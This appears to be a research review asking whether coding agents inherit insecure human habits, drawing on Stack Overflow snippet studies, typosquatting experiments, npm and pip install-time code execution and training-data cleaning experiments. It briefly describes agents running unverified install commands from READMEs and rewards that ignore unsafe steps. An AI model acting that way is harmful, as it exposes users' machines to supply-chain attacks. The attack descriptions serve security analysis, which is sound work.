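# Do coding agents inherit insecure human developer habits from their training data?

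## Insecure habits and the ways an agent could acquire them

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and installs software to complete a programming task. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot. Their models learned to program largely from code and text that people had put online, and programmers often copy, install and run code they have not checked. It is harder to tell whether agents learned these habits from their training data than whether they have them, because an agent can be careless for other reasons.

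### How an agent works, and what an installation does

A language model only produces text. A second program, the harness, passes it the task, runs its commands and sets its permissions; *Harness Engineering* (2026) defines the harness as everything in the agent except the model. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the two work together in OpenAI's agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its own instructions, a list of tools the model may call, a note on permissions and the user's request. The model outputs either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, for example to run a shell command. The harness runs any tool requested, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs a message to the user, and by then the harness may have run hundreds of commands.

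Some of those commands install packages from a registry, a public store of other people's software such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Running `pip install` with a package's name fetches the package and everything it depends on, and may run the package's code during installation. This happens with source distributions, which the installer has to build on the user's machine. Coopersmith (2026), in *pip absolute path traversal during download from malicious package indexes*, forwarded a Python security notice warning that installing a source distribution from an untrusted index "executes code during install time". Prebuilt Python packages skip the build step, but their code still runs as soon as a program loads them.

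npm was looser until recently. As GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains, the installer automatically ran any setup script that a dependency contained. *npms defaults are bad* (2026) recounts how an attacker used this against axios, a popular library for web requests. The attacker published a harmless package, followed it eighteen hours later with a malicious version, and made that version a dependency of a hijacked axios release. Installing the release was enough to put a remote-access tool on the machine. Version 12, which GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July, blocks such scripts unless the developer allows them. Malicious code can still wait until the program loads it.

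Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, use the term "install gap" for the lack of any check on a package between the moment a document names it and the moment its code runs. For an installation to be safe, they say, the package should come from a trusted source, have the name the developer meant, and be a version with no known unpatched flaw. A typosquat does not meet the second condition. It is a package registered under a near-miss of a popular name to catch mistakes, such as `tdqm` on PyPI, which swaps two letters of the real `tqdm`. A known-vulnerable version, a release with a publicly recorded security flaw, does not meet the third condition even when the name and source are right.

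Verification means checking the name, source, version or contents of code before running it. Some publishers help by attaching provenance signals, which are evidence of where software came from, such as a signature or a list of components. Opening a signature file without testing the signature does not count as verification.

### Insecure code and unsafe actions

Insecure code contains a weakness that an attacker could use. For example, an agent might write a login page that puts whatever a visitor types directly into a database query. A visitor who types a fragment of query language instead of a name may then be able to read other people's records.

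An agent might write a faultless login page but, while building it, install a package it found in a forum answer without checking who publishes it. This is an unsafe action, meaning a step the agent takes during its work without a check that the risk calls for. The action is unsafe even if the package turns out to be harmless, because the agent had no grounds for thinking it was.

Insecure code is much easier to study than unsafe actions, because a static analyser, a tool that searches code for suspect patterns without running it, can check files in bulk. Unsafe actions leave little trace. For example, the file that lists a project's packages looks the same whether the programmer spent an hour reading their source code or typed the names from memory. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) describes a finished repository as the "terminal state" of a process whose planning and trial and error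 are missing from the record. The same is true of work that agents submit. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentLogs* that a pull request, the bundle of changes that a contributor proposes to a project, does not show which commands the agent executed or whether it ran the tests. Those details appear only in the agent's log.

So evidence about insecure code cannot settle the question about unsafe actions. Public code contains many badly built queries for a model to learn from, but very little of it shows whether a programmer checked a package before installing it. Proof that models reproduce those queries would not show why an agent installs a package without checking it.

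Agents could plausibly learn careless actions too, but from prose. Setup guides, tutorials and forum answers commonly give the install command with no check before it. A model that learns from them learns the sequence without the check, whether or not the people who wrote them ran one themselves. On this view, agents would inherit what programmers write down, which may be better or worse than what programmers do.

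### What each stage of training teaches

In pre-training, a model learns to predict a large body of text and code. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that really came next more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The procedure doesn't check whether the code is good, so if a file contains an unsafe query, the model is trained to predict that query.

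Post-training then trains the model further on instructions, preferences and task rewards. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes an openly released coding model from China that learned from both human code and another model's work. Its prediction stage used GitHub code in 370 programming languages, including about 600 billion tokens arranged as whole repositories, and pull requests recast as problems with solutions. The corpus also included records of agent sessions produced by a larger Qwen model. The developers discarded sessions that failed the task or contained malformed tool calls, but these filters would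 keep a session with a careless installation if it passed both checks. Any habits the model learned from these sessions came directly from another model and only indirectly from people. In fine-tuning, the developers filtered some of the candidate answers for security as well as correctness, so post-training can also counteract habits learned from the corpus.

What reinforcement learning teaches depends on the score. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, call training of this kind a standard stage for coding agents and publish the reward they used:

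reward = (share of requested checks passed) × (1 if all existing tests still pass, otherwise 0)

An attempt that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks scores 0.25, but one that satisfies all 12 and breaks one of a hundred existing tests scores 0. The formula ignores how the agent reached its result, so two attempts that end in equally good programs score the same even if one installed a package from a stranger's server and the other checked first.

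### The "bad habits" hypothesis of 2021

People have suspected that code models inherit human carelessness for about as long as the models have been in commercial use. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that completed Python code and whose descendants later powered GitHub Copilot. (OpenAI's current agent of the same name is a much later system.) The training set was 159 gigabytes of Python from 54 million public repositories. Because such code is untrusted and some of it is insecure, the paper suggested, as a simple mental model, that Codex can pick up "bad habits" from its training data.

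The researchers had Codex models of several sizes write code that sets up encryption, drawing about 30,000 samples from five prompts across different libraries. They counted a result as clearly insecure if it used an RSA key shorter than 2,048 bits or the AES cipher in ECB mode, which encrypts identical blocks of data identically and so reveals patterns in the data. Experts agree that programmers should generally avoid both. Codex models of every size chose them frequently, with no robust trend across a roughly tenfold range of sizes.

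Chen and colleagues took the missing trend as a sign that the problem, at least in this case, was misalignment, by which they mean that a model capable of the better output produces the worse one anyway. If inability had been the cause, one would expect larger models to do better. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence is thin because the test covered only two encryption settings and models of at most 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They called for a larger study. The results make imitation a natural guess, but the test did not vary the training data or compare the rate of weak settings in the output with the rate in the corpus, so that explanation remains untested.

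The 2021 model also could not take an unsafe action, because it only completed text and a person decided what to run. The paper's closest test of unsafe actions looked at the package names Codex suggested. Codex seldom suggested a malicious package unprompted, but when the researchers typed the misspelled beginning of the name of a typosquatting package that PyPI had already removed, it completed the name. The term "bad habits" could apply to a model's actions as well as its code only once harnesses let models run their own commands.

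The hypothesis is still repeated, sometimes as settled fact. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) states that a model trained on public human code reproduces the insecurity of that code, and cites the similarity of different models' errors as evidence. A shared training corpus could explain that similarity, but so could similar post-training or programming languages that make certain mistakes easy for anyone.

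### Five explanations for the same mistake

A coding agent setting up a project might find an install command in the README, the project's introductory document, that points to an unfamiliar registry. If the agent runs the command, it executes code from a stranger. A hurried programmer might do the same, but the resemblance is little evidence of the cause. At least five explanations fit this behavior, and several could be true at once. Telling them apart requires experiments designed to do so.

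The first possible explanation is strict imitation, meaning that a model behaves a certain way because its training data contained examples of that behaviour. The agent would run the install command unchecked because install commands appear that way in the text it learned from. If so, an otherwise identical model trained on more careful examples should check more often, even in an empty project with nothing to copy.

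Context copying is easy to confuse with this. The model reproduces a pattern from the files it is reading; perhaps other scripts in the project already install from odd servers. Chen and colleagues found an early form of it in a separate experiment, where they put three solved examples before each of 158 programming problems, using correct solutions in one version and subtly buggy ones in the other. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, even when the prompt told it to write correct code. Unlike the use of weak encryption settings, this effect grew with model size. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports a similar tendency for security flaws in current agents. If context copying is the cause, the same model's carelessness should vary with the surrounding files.

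Habits learned in training and flaws copied from the project are not fully separate. In a training corpus, files that begin with flawed code presumably tend to contain more of it later, so a model trained to predict them learns to continue flawed code with more flawed code. An agent that copies a particular flaw from a project may therefore have learned in training to copy flaws.

Agents can also acquire insecure habits by being trained to follow instructions. An install command in a README looks like an instruction, and Bagmar and Saraf describe agents that follow setup guides without questioning a package's name, source or version. This explanation doesn't depend on human carelessness in the training data. If it is right, an agent should run a check just as readily when the README asks for one.

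Insecure habits could instead come from post-training that rewards only working results. Under a reward like the one Mehta and colleagues used, checking a package's origin earns nothing, so training does not teach the model to check or reinforce the habit if it already exists. Their trained model finished in fewer steps, with the median on one benchmark falling from 150 to 98. It may have dropped unrewarded steps, or it may just as easily have made fewer mistakes. If this explanation is right, unsafe actions should become more common as such training continues, mainly where a check would not have changed the score.

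Finally, the harness may run commands without checking them. Some harnesses show the user each command and wait for approval, while others can be set to run everything immediately. None of the four that Bagmar and Saraf examined automatically looked up a package before installing it. Approval prompts may not add much scrutiny either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of them, and the company has since made an automated reviewer the default for most individual and team plans. A harness can also enforce its own checks through hooks, which *YUL* (2026) describes as programs that run at fixed points in the loop and can block a command before it executes. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) notes that developers update harnesses far more often than they retrain models, so an agent's behaviour can change overnight even when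 its model stays the same. If the harness is responsible, moving the same model to a different harness should change how often unsafe installations go through. The harness would then explain why nothing stopped the command, but not necessarily why the model proposed it, since a model that can run any command can also run one that looks the package up.

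## Studies of how programmers copy, install and run code they have not checked

Knowing how common careless habits are among programmers, and why programmers have them, helps us judge whether agents inherited those habits. Copying is the easiest habit to study because researchers can look for copied code in finished programs. Much of the research concerns Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site where programmers post short pieces of code, called snippets, that others can paste into their own work.

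### Insecure snippets in Android apps

In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) measured how much insecure code from the site turned up in Android apps. They searched a March 2016 copy of Stack Overflow, with about 818,000 questions on Android and 1.17 million answers, and found 3,834 distinct snippets that called a security library, for example to encrypt data or open a protected connection.

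Two reviewers read the 1,360 snippets that came from answers and labelled each one secure or insecure, and a third settled disagreements. They reserved "insecure" for clear weaknesses, such as broken ciphers, encryption keys written into the code or RSA keys shorter than 2,048 bits. A snippet that merely fell short of best practice counted as secure. The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on all 3,834 snippets. The classifier used only the words and symbols in a snippet and did not model what the code does. In the best of five test runs, it caught 65 of 84 insecure snippets and wrongly flagged 7 of 188 secure ones. Across the full set, it labelled 1,161 snippets insecure, about 30%.

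Finding the snippets inside apps was harder, because developers compile an app before they publish it and the original text is gone. The researchers translated snippets and apps into a common intermediate form. For each method, a named block of code, they drew a graph of which instructions use data produced by which others. They turned each independent part of the graph into a list of counts, such as the number of calls it contains, and compared the snippet's list *x* with the app's list *y*:

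similarity = Σ min(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ max(xᵢ, yᵢ)

Identical lists score 1. If the snippet's counts are 10 and 9 and the app's are 10 and 10, the score is 19/20, or 0.95. A match needed a score of at least 0.91. A short snippet can have the same graph as unrelated code by chance, so the app also had to contain the snippet's constants, such as a cipher name, and its calls to security functions.

The team ran this search on 1,305,820 free apps from Google Play and found insecure snippets in 196,403 (15%). Only 73,839 apps contained a security-related snippet that was secure.

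Of the 196,403 apps with an insecure snippet, 180,388 contain the same one. When an app opens an encrypted connection, the server presents a certificate, and the app should check that a recognised authority signed it and that it belongs to that server. In Java, a component called a trust manager does part of this checking. The snippet replaces it with one whose methods are empty, so the app accepts any certificate and an attacker on the same network can pose as the server. The other insecure snippets together appear in 43,941 apps. Some apps have both, so about 152,000 are in the count only because of the empty trust manager.

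The match for that snippet is the weakest in the study. Its methods are empty, so there was no graph of instructions to compare, and the researchers instead looked for empty methods with the three names that a trust manager uses. An app would also match if its developer had written those methods unaided or taken them from a blog. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully prove where a snippet came from. They think Stack Overflow is very likely the source, because it is the most popular site of its kind and snippets with more views appear in more apps.

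Another reason to doubt that developers copied this code from Stack Overflow is that far more apps matched a snippet from a question (198,347) than one from an answer (40,786). People who ask for help usually paste in code they already have, so some of this code may have gone from apps to Stack Overflow, or to both from somewhere else.

The study does establish that around 15% of free Android apps in 2016 contained code with a plain weakness, usually a disabled certificate check, wherever the developers got it. An earlier survey that Fischer and colleagues cite found that 8% of 13,500 popular free apps were open to the kind of interception that a disabled check allows. The evidence of copying is stronger for the other snippets, which had to match the app code in structure and constants. The most common encryption snippet, found in about 18,000 apps, used AES in ECB mode, the same weak setting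 that repeatedly appeared in code from OpenAI's Codex models in 2021. The similarity is suggestive, but the developers and the models may not have copied the setting from bad advice. Java uses ECB by default when a programmer asks for "AES" without naming a mode.

A count like this also can't be used to infer motive, since an empty trust manager looks the same whether or not the developer knew what it did. Apps contained snippets with security warnings in the comments more often than snippets without them, and the empty trust manager itself had such warnings. This result seems relevant to motive, but popular snippets attract more copying and more comments of every kind, so it isn't enough to conclude that developers read the warnings and ignored them.

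### An experiment on where programmers look for help

*You Get Where You're Looking for* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment on why people choose insecure code. The researchers gave 54 people in the United States and Germany, most of them students, four tasks in a half-finished Android app, with 20 to 30 minutes for each. One group could consult only Stack Overflow, another only Android's official documentation, a third only two books, and the fourth any source. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe the same experiment in a shorter article.

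Every task had secure and insecure solutions. In one, participants had to switch a connection to encryption although the server's certificate carried the wrong name. A careful programmer could make an exception for that one server or require a correct certificate. The quick solution was to accept every certificate, which is what the empty trust manager does. The instructions did not mention security.

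With 13 or 14 people in each group, a group could produce at most 56 solutions. The researchers first checked whether each one worked and then judged the security of those that did:

| Allowed source | Working solutions | Working and secure | Working but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 17 |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 10 |
| Books | 37 | 27 | 10 |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 3 |

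Only 51% of the working solutions in the Stack Overflow group were secure, compared with 86% in the documentation group, a statistically significant difference. Unlike the app count, this result is causal evidence, because the researchers assigned people to groups in rotation. The difference therefore cannot come from careless people preferring Stack Overflow. The groups also did not differ significantly in how often they thought about security.

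The percentages make Stack Overflow look worse than the raw numbers do, though. Its users produced 18 secure working solutions, the same number as the documentation group. They also produced 17 insecure ones, while the documentation group more often ended up with nothing that worked. Participants who had only the documentation or the books could often explain the secure approach correctly but not turn it into code. Much of the insecure code in this experiment was therefore written where there would otherwise have been no working solution, and only some of it can have replaced secure code.

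One participant said "I know this is a very bad idea" and used the snippet anyway. Participants did not mention security while thinking aloud in 79% of tasks, although when asked afterwards they said they had considered it in 60%. Participants who could use any source tended to start with the official documentation, then paste something from Stack Overflow as the time limit approached. Thinking about security did not always help. In the certificate task, nine of the 20 people who mentioned it eventually gave up because the task was too difficult or would take too long for a study.

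Laboratory conditions can exaggerate these results. Another participant said "for a real app, you should not do this!" before using an insecure snippet, which suggests that some people take less care with a researcher's app than with their own. The time limits were also tight, though many programmers face tight deadlines at work. Experience made little difference. The 14 current or recent professionals completed slightly more tasks than the others, but about two thirds of the working solutions were secure in both groups.

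Acar and colleagues also surveyed developers who had apps on Google Play. Most of those who had looked up certificates or encryption said they did so the same way they would for any other programming problem. Only 295 of the 50,000 developers emailed completed the survey, so their answers may not represent the rest.

The researchers then read the Stack Overflow threads that participants had visited. Of the 41 threads on the right topic, 20 contained code ready to paste. In ten of those 20, all the code was insecure, and only three of the ten discussed the security implications. Language models later learned from this kind of text. It would include certificate errors followed by code that turns off the certificate check, often with no warning that doing so is insecure.

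### Votes, reputation and revisions

Copying from strangers would be more defensible if the site's signals helped programmers find secure answers. Users vote on answers, the person who asked can mark one as accepted, and writers earn reputation points when others like their answers. Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, compared these signals for 785 secure and 644 insecure answers about Java security that they had labelled by hand.

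Accepted answers were insecure as often as answers overall, at 45%. Reputation was a slightly better guide to security. Users with at least 20,000 points, whom the site calls trusted, wrote 208 of the answers, and 34% of those were insecure. The writers of secure answers had somewhat higher reputations on average, but the effect was negligible.

In the study, insecure answers had an average vote score of 14 and secure ones 5. This is not good evidence that voters preferred insecure code, because the difference is nowhere near statistically significant (p = 0.97) and a few very popular posts can raise an average a lot. The safer conclusion is that a high score does not indicate whether an answer is secure or insecure.

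Advice on certificates was the worst, with 355 of 505 answers on encrypted connections insecure. The largest cluster of near-identical insecure snippets appeared in 32 answers. One of these included a warning not to use the code in a real product, six had at least one comment about the weakness, and the other 25 had neither. Fischer and colleagues attribute much of this repetition to users who paste the same answer under many questions to earn points. Some people who supply snippets therefore also copy code without checking it.

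The researchers sampled only code that appeared more than once on the site, so their 45% does not describe Stack Overflow as a whole. They also studied posts rather than readers. Poor signals harm readers only if readers follow them, and there is little evidence on whether they do. In the 2017 app study, the answers whose insecure snippets appeared in the most apps had an average score of 7.2, compared with 6.4 for those whose snippets appeared in the fewest.

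Stack Overflow users also edit old posts, so findings about the site can go out of date. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, repeated what they could of six earlier studies of the site's code, using newer copies of the site. Four gave significantly different results. In the Python study, for instance, the share of questions with at least one insecure answer fell from 18.1% to 4.9%. In the C and C++ study, the number of snippets with detectable weaknesses rose from 11,748 to 30,254. Some of that rise may come from changed methods, since the original language filter was no longer available and Jallow and Bugiel used a newer static analyser.

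The two studies whose findings still held were both by Fischer's group. Jallow and Bugiel could not repeat the search through apps because parts of the original software no longer worked and they did not have the classifier. Instead, they traced 2,370 of the labelled snippets from the 2017 study through seven years of edits. The original reviewers and classifier had labelled 687 of these insecure, and edits had fixed nine of them by September 2023. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that few users have the expertise in cryptography to spot such mistakes. They also counted 24,767 newer answers on related topics, and estimate that the number of insecure snippets has grown since 2016. The number of apps that contain insecure snippets today is unknown.

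A developer who assembled a training corpus from Stack Overflow in 2023 would have collected nearly all of those insecure snippets as they stood in 2016, so corrections made on the site would have done little to improve the training data.

### Installing packages under the wrong name

Programmers can see the code they paste, but when they install a package they usually see only its name. For his bachelor's thesis at the University of Hamburg, Nikolai Tschacher tested how carefully they read that name. He uploaded about 200 harmless packages with wrong but plausible names to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. Installing one ran a small program that reported to a university server and printed a warning that this was probably the wrong package.

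Later papers often cite the result, sometimes incorrectly. Bagmar and Saraf describe it as 45,334 installations in two weeks. Tschacher, quoted in Nuclear Monster's *Typosquatting Package Managers* (2016), gives 45,334 as the number of web requests that reached the server. These requests came from 17,289 distinct internet addresses. The two numbers differ mainly because pip ran the setup file twice for each installation. The experiment also lasted longer than two weeks, running in two phases totaling about two months, according to Edge's *Typosquatting in package repositories* (2016).

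The number of addresses is therefore the better measure, though it does not equal the number of people. People in one office can share an address, and some of the machines were probably automated, since Edge reports that about a tenth of the addresses Tschacher could resolve to a name belonged to Amazon's cloud service. PyPI accounted for 15,221 addresses, RubyGems for 1,631 and npm for 525. Edge reports that 43% of installers had administrator rights, and a real attacker could have taken over those machines completely.

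Few people seem to have noticed the warning. It linked to a page about the experiment, and Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code* reports that hardly anyone visited that page. But a user who understood the printed warning didn't need the link, so the low traffic doesn't prove that everyone missed the warning.

Tschacher's experiment shows that careless installation was common enough for one student to run code on thousands of machines. It does not give an error rate, because nobody counted how many people typed the right name in the same weeks. A later test, described in *typosquatting nltk on pypi*, also lacks this count. Partridge registered `ntlk`, a misspelling of the language-processing library `nltk`, as an empty package that displayed the correct name to users. In about seven months, Partridge recorded 28,839 installations from 10,938 addresses.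 That is 2.6 per address, almost the same ratio as in Tschacher's data, so repeat runs may inflate this installation count as well.

Some of the wrong names came from mistaken ideas about packages rather than typos. Tschacher's program also read the command history on some machines to see which other wrong names people had tried. It found names such as `urllib2`, which was part of Python's standard library and needed no installation, and `scikit`, a shortened form of `scikit-learn`. Tschacher registered some of these names for the second phase, and they worked well.

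The distinction matters for coding agents because a language model doesn't make typing slips, but it could learn a wrong name from files that contain it. Bagmar and Saraf found that in June 2026, more than 960 requirements files on GitHub, which specify the packages a Python project needs, listed `tdqm` instead of `tqdm`. A deprecated package called `sklearn` had 1.77 million downloads in 30 days, despite a warning to install `scikit-learn` instead. That mistake is natural because programs load the library under the name `sklearn`. Both counts are rough, since the file count includes copies of the same project and a single wrong line in an automated build can cause thousands of downloads.

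Public files also make unusual sources look routine. Bagmar and Saraf counted more than 5,500 README files and more than 6,900 requirements files with an option that makes pip search an additional registry. Many uses are legitimate. For example, PyTorch, a machine-learning library, distributes builds for graphics cards from its own server. But a person or a model that has seen the option thousands of times has little reason to question another unfamiliar address. This supports the idea that agents could learn careless installation habits from written instructions, since the instructions are on record regardless of what their writers did on their own machines.

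### Choosing packages by reputation

Bagmar and Saraf cite two earlier studies that found developers judge a dependency by its reputation and do not review its code. Another study they cite found that installing an average npm package means implicitly trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. This helps explain the lack of review, since hardly anyone could read all that code before installing a package, and much of it would have changed by the next release.

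A package's reputation is some evidence of its quality, and it probably steers people away from many bad packages. But the reputation belongs to the package's name, and the code behind that name can change. The axios attack used a hijacked release of the real package, so a developer who judged by reputation would have installed it with confidence. Typosquatting also defeats this check, because the developer checks the reputation of one package but installs another with a similar name.

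A signature could close part of this gap by proving who published a file, but the tools have not made signatures easy to check. Bagmar and Saraf cite research showing that no mainstream package manager let users verify a package's authenticity before installing it. Programmers can record a package's hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and have the installer refuse any file that doesn't match. This protects them against later tampering, but if they recorded the hash of the wrong package, the installer will fetch the wrong package again. When programmers skip these checks, the cause may be their tools as much as carelessness.

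### Accepting code written by AI

AI assistants gave programmers a new source of code to paste. In *Insecure by design?*, a briefing paper from January 2026, Glas, Nirschl and colleagues see using this code without checking it as a continuation of the habit that Fischer and colleagues measured. Developers often accept code if it compiles and produces the expected result. Beginners may skip security checks because they do not know that the code could have a weakness or what one would look like.

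Experienced developers make a related mistake. Glas and colleagues cite a 2023 user study by Perry and colleagues for the finding that developers often assume the AI "knows better" and place too much confidence in its output. They also cite interviews, published by Klemmer and colleagues in 2024, in which developers were confident that they could catch flaws in AI-written code. According to the briefing, their ability did not match that confidence. Interviews are good evidence of how confident developers are, but researchers would have to give them flawed code and count the flaws they catch to measure their ability.

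An assistant also gives programmers fewer reasons to stop and compare answers than Stack Overflow did. A thread may contain a second answer or a comment warning that the first one is dangerous, whereas an assistant usually gives one answer tailored to the user's project. Few of the insecure threads carried a warning, which limits how much protection is lost. But Glas and colleagues argue that a tailored answer also creates an impression of reliability that leads users to assume the code is safe.

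These studies concern assistants from 2023 and 2024. Whether programmers trust an assistant's code too much depends on how good the code is, and models have become much better since then, so the studies are a poor guide to the size of the problem today. Programmers may well still accept code without checking it. Claude Code users approve the great majority of permission prompts, which suggests that they do, but this would also make sense if nearly all the commands were harmless.

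Model-written code that programmers accept also makes inheritance harder to study. Programmers publish much of this code, and later models train on it. If a recent model writes an insecure query, it may have learned from an earlier model's code that a person accepted with little or no checking. An apparent human habit in recent training data therefore partly reflects people's failure to reject insecure model output.

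### Is checking worth the time?

Many programmers would defend these habits. Checking takes time, most packages and snippets are harmless, and someone who examined everything would never finish anything. The defence is partly right, and a simple inequality helps to show where. A check is worth making if

c < q × d × L

where *c* is the cost of the check, *q* the probability that the code is harmful, *d* the share of harmful code that the check would catch, and *L* the loss if it runs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a compromised laptop costs 40 hours of work and that the check never misses. Comparing a package's name with the one on the project's website takes ten seconds, so it pays off if more than one installation in 14,400 is harmful. Reading the package's code for four hours pays off only if more than one in ten is. If the package brings 79 others with it and each takes as long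 to read, the reading would cost nearly eight times as much as the attack.

Given these numbers, programmers are right not to read the source code of everything they install. They have much less reason to skip checking a package's name, and even a ten-second check would have exposed Tschacher's packages.

It is harder to tell how rare attacks are. Help Net Security reports that Tschacher found no malicious typosquats in circulation at the time of the experiment, so a programmer who mistyped a name in early 2016 probably ran little risk. The attack was not difficult, though, since Tschacher, then a student, had just reached 17,289 addresses with about 200 packages. Attackers choose their methods partly by what their victims fail to check, so a habit that is safe while nobody exploits it can become unsafe even if the programmer changes nothing.

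Automated checks have a drawback too, because they raise false alarms. *TypoSmart* (2025), a paper on detecting deceptive package names, reports that earlier detectors raised an alarm about once in every 200 to 1,000 installations, more often than customers would tolerate. If one installation in 100,000 were malicious, a developer would see between 100 and 500 alarms for each real attack, even with a detector that missed nothing. People who get that many false alarms learn to dismiss them. This is the best argument in the programmers' defense, because it applies even to checks that take no effort to start.

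In the laboratory, participants who used the official documentation wrote safer code but finished far fewer tasks than those who used Stack Overflow, which is consistent with the defence. However, the book group completed as many tasks as the Stack Overflow group and produced more secure solutions (27, compared with 18), so a good enough source could make code safer without reducing output. Yet when participants could choose freely, only one used a book.

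The defence is weakest for disabled certificate checks, because the developer saves time while the app's users bear the risk. A developer who pastes in an empty trust manager gets rid of an error message in a minute. Everyone who installs the app is then exposed on every untrusted network for as long as they use it, and has no practical way of finding out. In the inequality, the developer has set *L* to their own loss, which is close to zero. Fischer and colleagues found insecure snippets in 4,243 finance apps and 2,000 medical ones.

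A coding agent can look up a package's owner, age and download count in a few seconds, without interrupting anyone's train of thought. An agent that skips the lookup because people do would be copying their shortcut without their main reason for taking it.

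## Training-data experiments: does insecure code in the corpus reappear in the output?

The most direct way to find out whether a model imitates insecure code is to change its training data and keep everything else the same. Researchers can train one copy of a model on code as people published it and another on the same code without the flawed parts, then give both copies the same tasks. If the second copy writes fewer flaws, the flawed examples probably caused some of the first copy's flaws. Counting flaws in a finished model's output can't show whether the training data caused them. But training a large model twice is expensive, and companies rarely publish their training data, so the experiments below use small open models.

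### One model, two versions of the data

In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) took Python functions with written descriptions from The Stack, a public collection of source code. They used 4,413,130 functions for training and held back another 551,641 for testing.

They then checked the training functions with Semgrep, a static analyser, using 686 rules, 582 of them about security. Semgrep flagged 219,723 functions (4.98%) for at least one fault and found another 37,253 (0.84%) that were not valid Python. The researchers fine-tuned a DeepSeek-Coder model with 1.3 billion parameters on all the functions, and a second copy on the 4,156,154 that remained after they removed both groups. Each model received the description and opening line of every test function and wrote the rest. Semgrep then checked the results:

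| | Before fine-tuning | Trained on all functions | Trained on cleaned functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with a flagged fault | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions that are not valid Python | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| Total faults | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 |
| Security faults (calculated) | about 5,150 | about 5,030 | about 2,760 |

Cleaning the data reduced the share of flagged functions from 5.85% to 2.16%, a 63% drop, with little effect on the model's programming ability. On a standard set of 164 problems, the model trained on all the data solved 51% and the one trained on cleaned data solved 50%.

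Improta and colleagues also compared the two outputs function by function and report an odds ratio of 6.37. If they calculated it in the usual way for paired data, roughly 24,000 functions were flagged only when the model was trained on the uncleaned data, and 3,800 only when it was trained on the cleaned data. The odds ratio is the first count divided by the second. About 8,000 functions were flagged in both outputs.

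The researchers also removed invalid Python functions from the training data, but the share of invalid output fell only from 7.13% to 6.68%. Since less than 1% of the training functions were invalid, the model must have been making most of these errors by itself. Removing bad examples should have little effect on faults that come from a model's limited ability. The flagged faults fell by far more, which is good evidence that the model was learning many of them from examples.

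### Security flaws and other faults

Most of these faults have little to do with security. The most common one in the training data was opening a file without specifying its character encoding, which can garble text on some machines. About 20% of the flagged training functions, or roughly 1% of the whole training set, had a security fault.

The paper does not give separate flagging rates for security, but the number of security faults can be calculated from the total number of faults and the share of each type. The model trained on everything produced about 5,030 security faults (6.87% of 73,251), and the cleaned model produced about 2,760 (12.29% of 22,466). Security faults therefore fell by about 45%, while all other faults fell by about 71%. The 45% is a better estimate for insecure code than the 63%, although the first is based on faults and the second on functions.

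One possible reason for the smaller drop is that some test descriptions require insecure code. The test functions came from the same collection as the training functions, and the researchers did not clean the test functions. The most common security weakness in the training data was unsafe deserialisation, in which a program rebuilds objects from a file that could contain an attacker's code. If a description requires a function that loads such a file in the usual Python format, a model can hardly write it safely, whatever its training data.

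Pre-training is another likely reason. Before fine-tuning, the model produced about 5,150 security faults on the same test, and fine-tuning on the uncleaned functions left that number almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the cleaned functions seems to have replaced only some of the insecure patterns the model had learned in pre-training.

A flagged weakness is also not always one that an attacker could exploit. In one example from the paper, the models had to create a hashed column from a vehicle's listing number. The model trained on all the data used MD5, an old hash function that attackers can defeat, while the model trained on cleaned data used the stronger SHA-256. Semgrep flagged only the MD5 version. Using MD5 for passwords would be a serious mistake, but it may be harmless if the program only needs a short label for each car.

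Some faults also appeared far more often in the output than copying would predict. Maintainability problems made up 65% of the faults in the uncleaned model's output, but affected only about 20% of the flagged training functions. Many were method names missing their parentheses or "if" statements whose branches do the same thing, which Improta and colleagues say people rarely write. Cleaning the training data still cut maintainability problems in the output from about 47,900 to 13,800. A few bad examples may have had a large effect, or the cleaned data may have led the model to write tidier code in general.

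### What the experiment leaves open

The main weakness of the design is that the researchers used Semgrep both to select the training data and to grade the output. A model trained only on code that passes Semgrep will learn to write code that passes Semgrep, whether by writing safer code or by writing the same weaknesses in forms that the rules don't recognise. The researchers checked 400 flagged faults by hand and judged 97.75% of them real, so false alarms are not much of a problem, but this check does not show how many weaknesses Semgrep missed.

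Semgrep may miss a lot of insecure code. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) ran several analysers on 250 programs written by language models for security-sensitive tasks. Semgrep flagged 16 and their own analyser flagged 162. They founded the company that makes their analyser, so they have an interest in the comparison. Many of the programs were in C, where the most common flaw was a memory calculation that has no direct equivalent in Python. But the gap was also large for Python, where Semgrep flagged 14 of 163 programs and their analyser flagged 82. Improta and colleagues could have checked for missed flaws by running a second analyser on both outputs or having people review a sample of the functions Semgrep passed.

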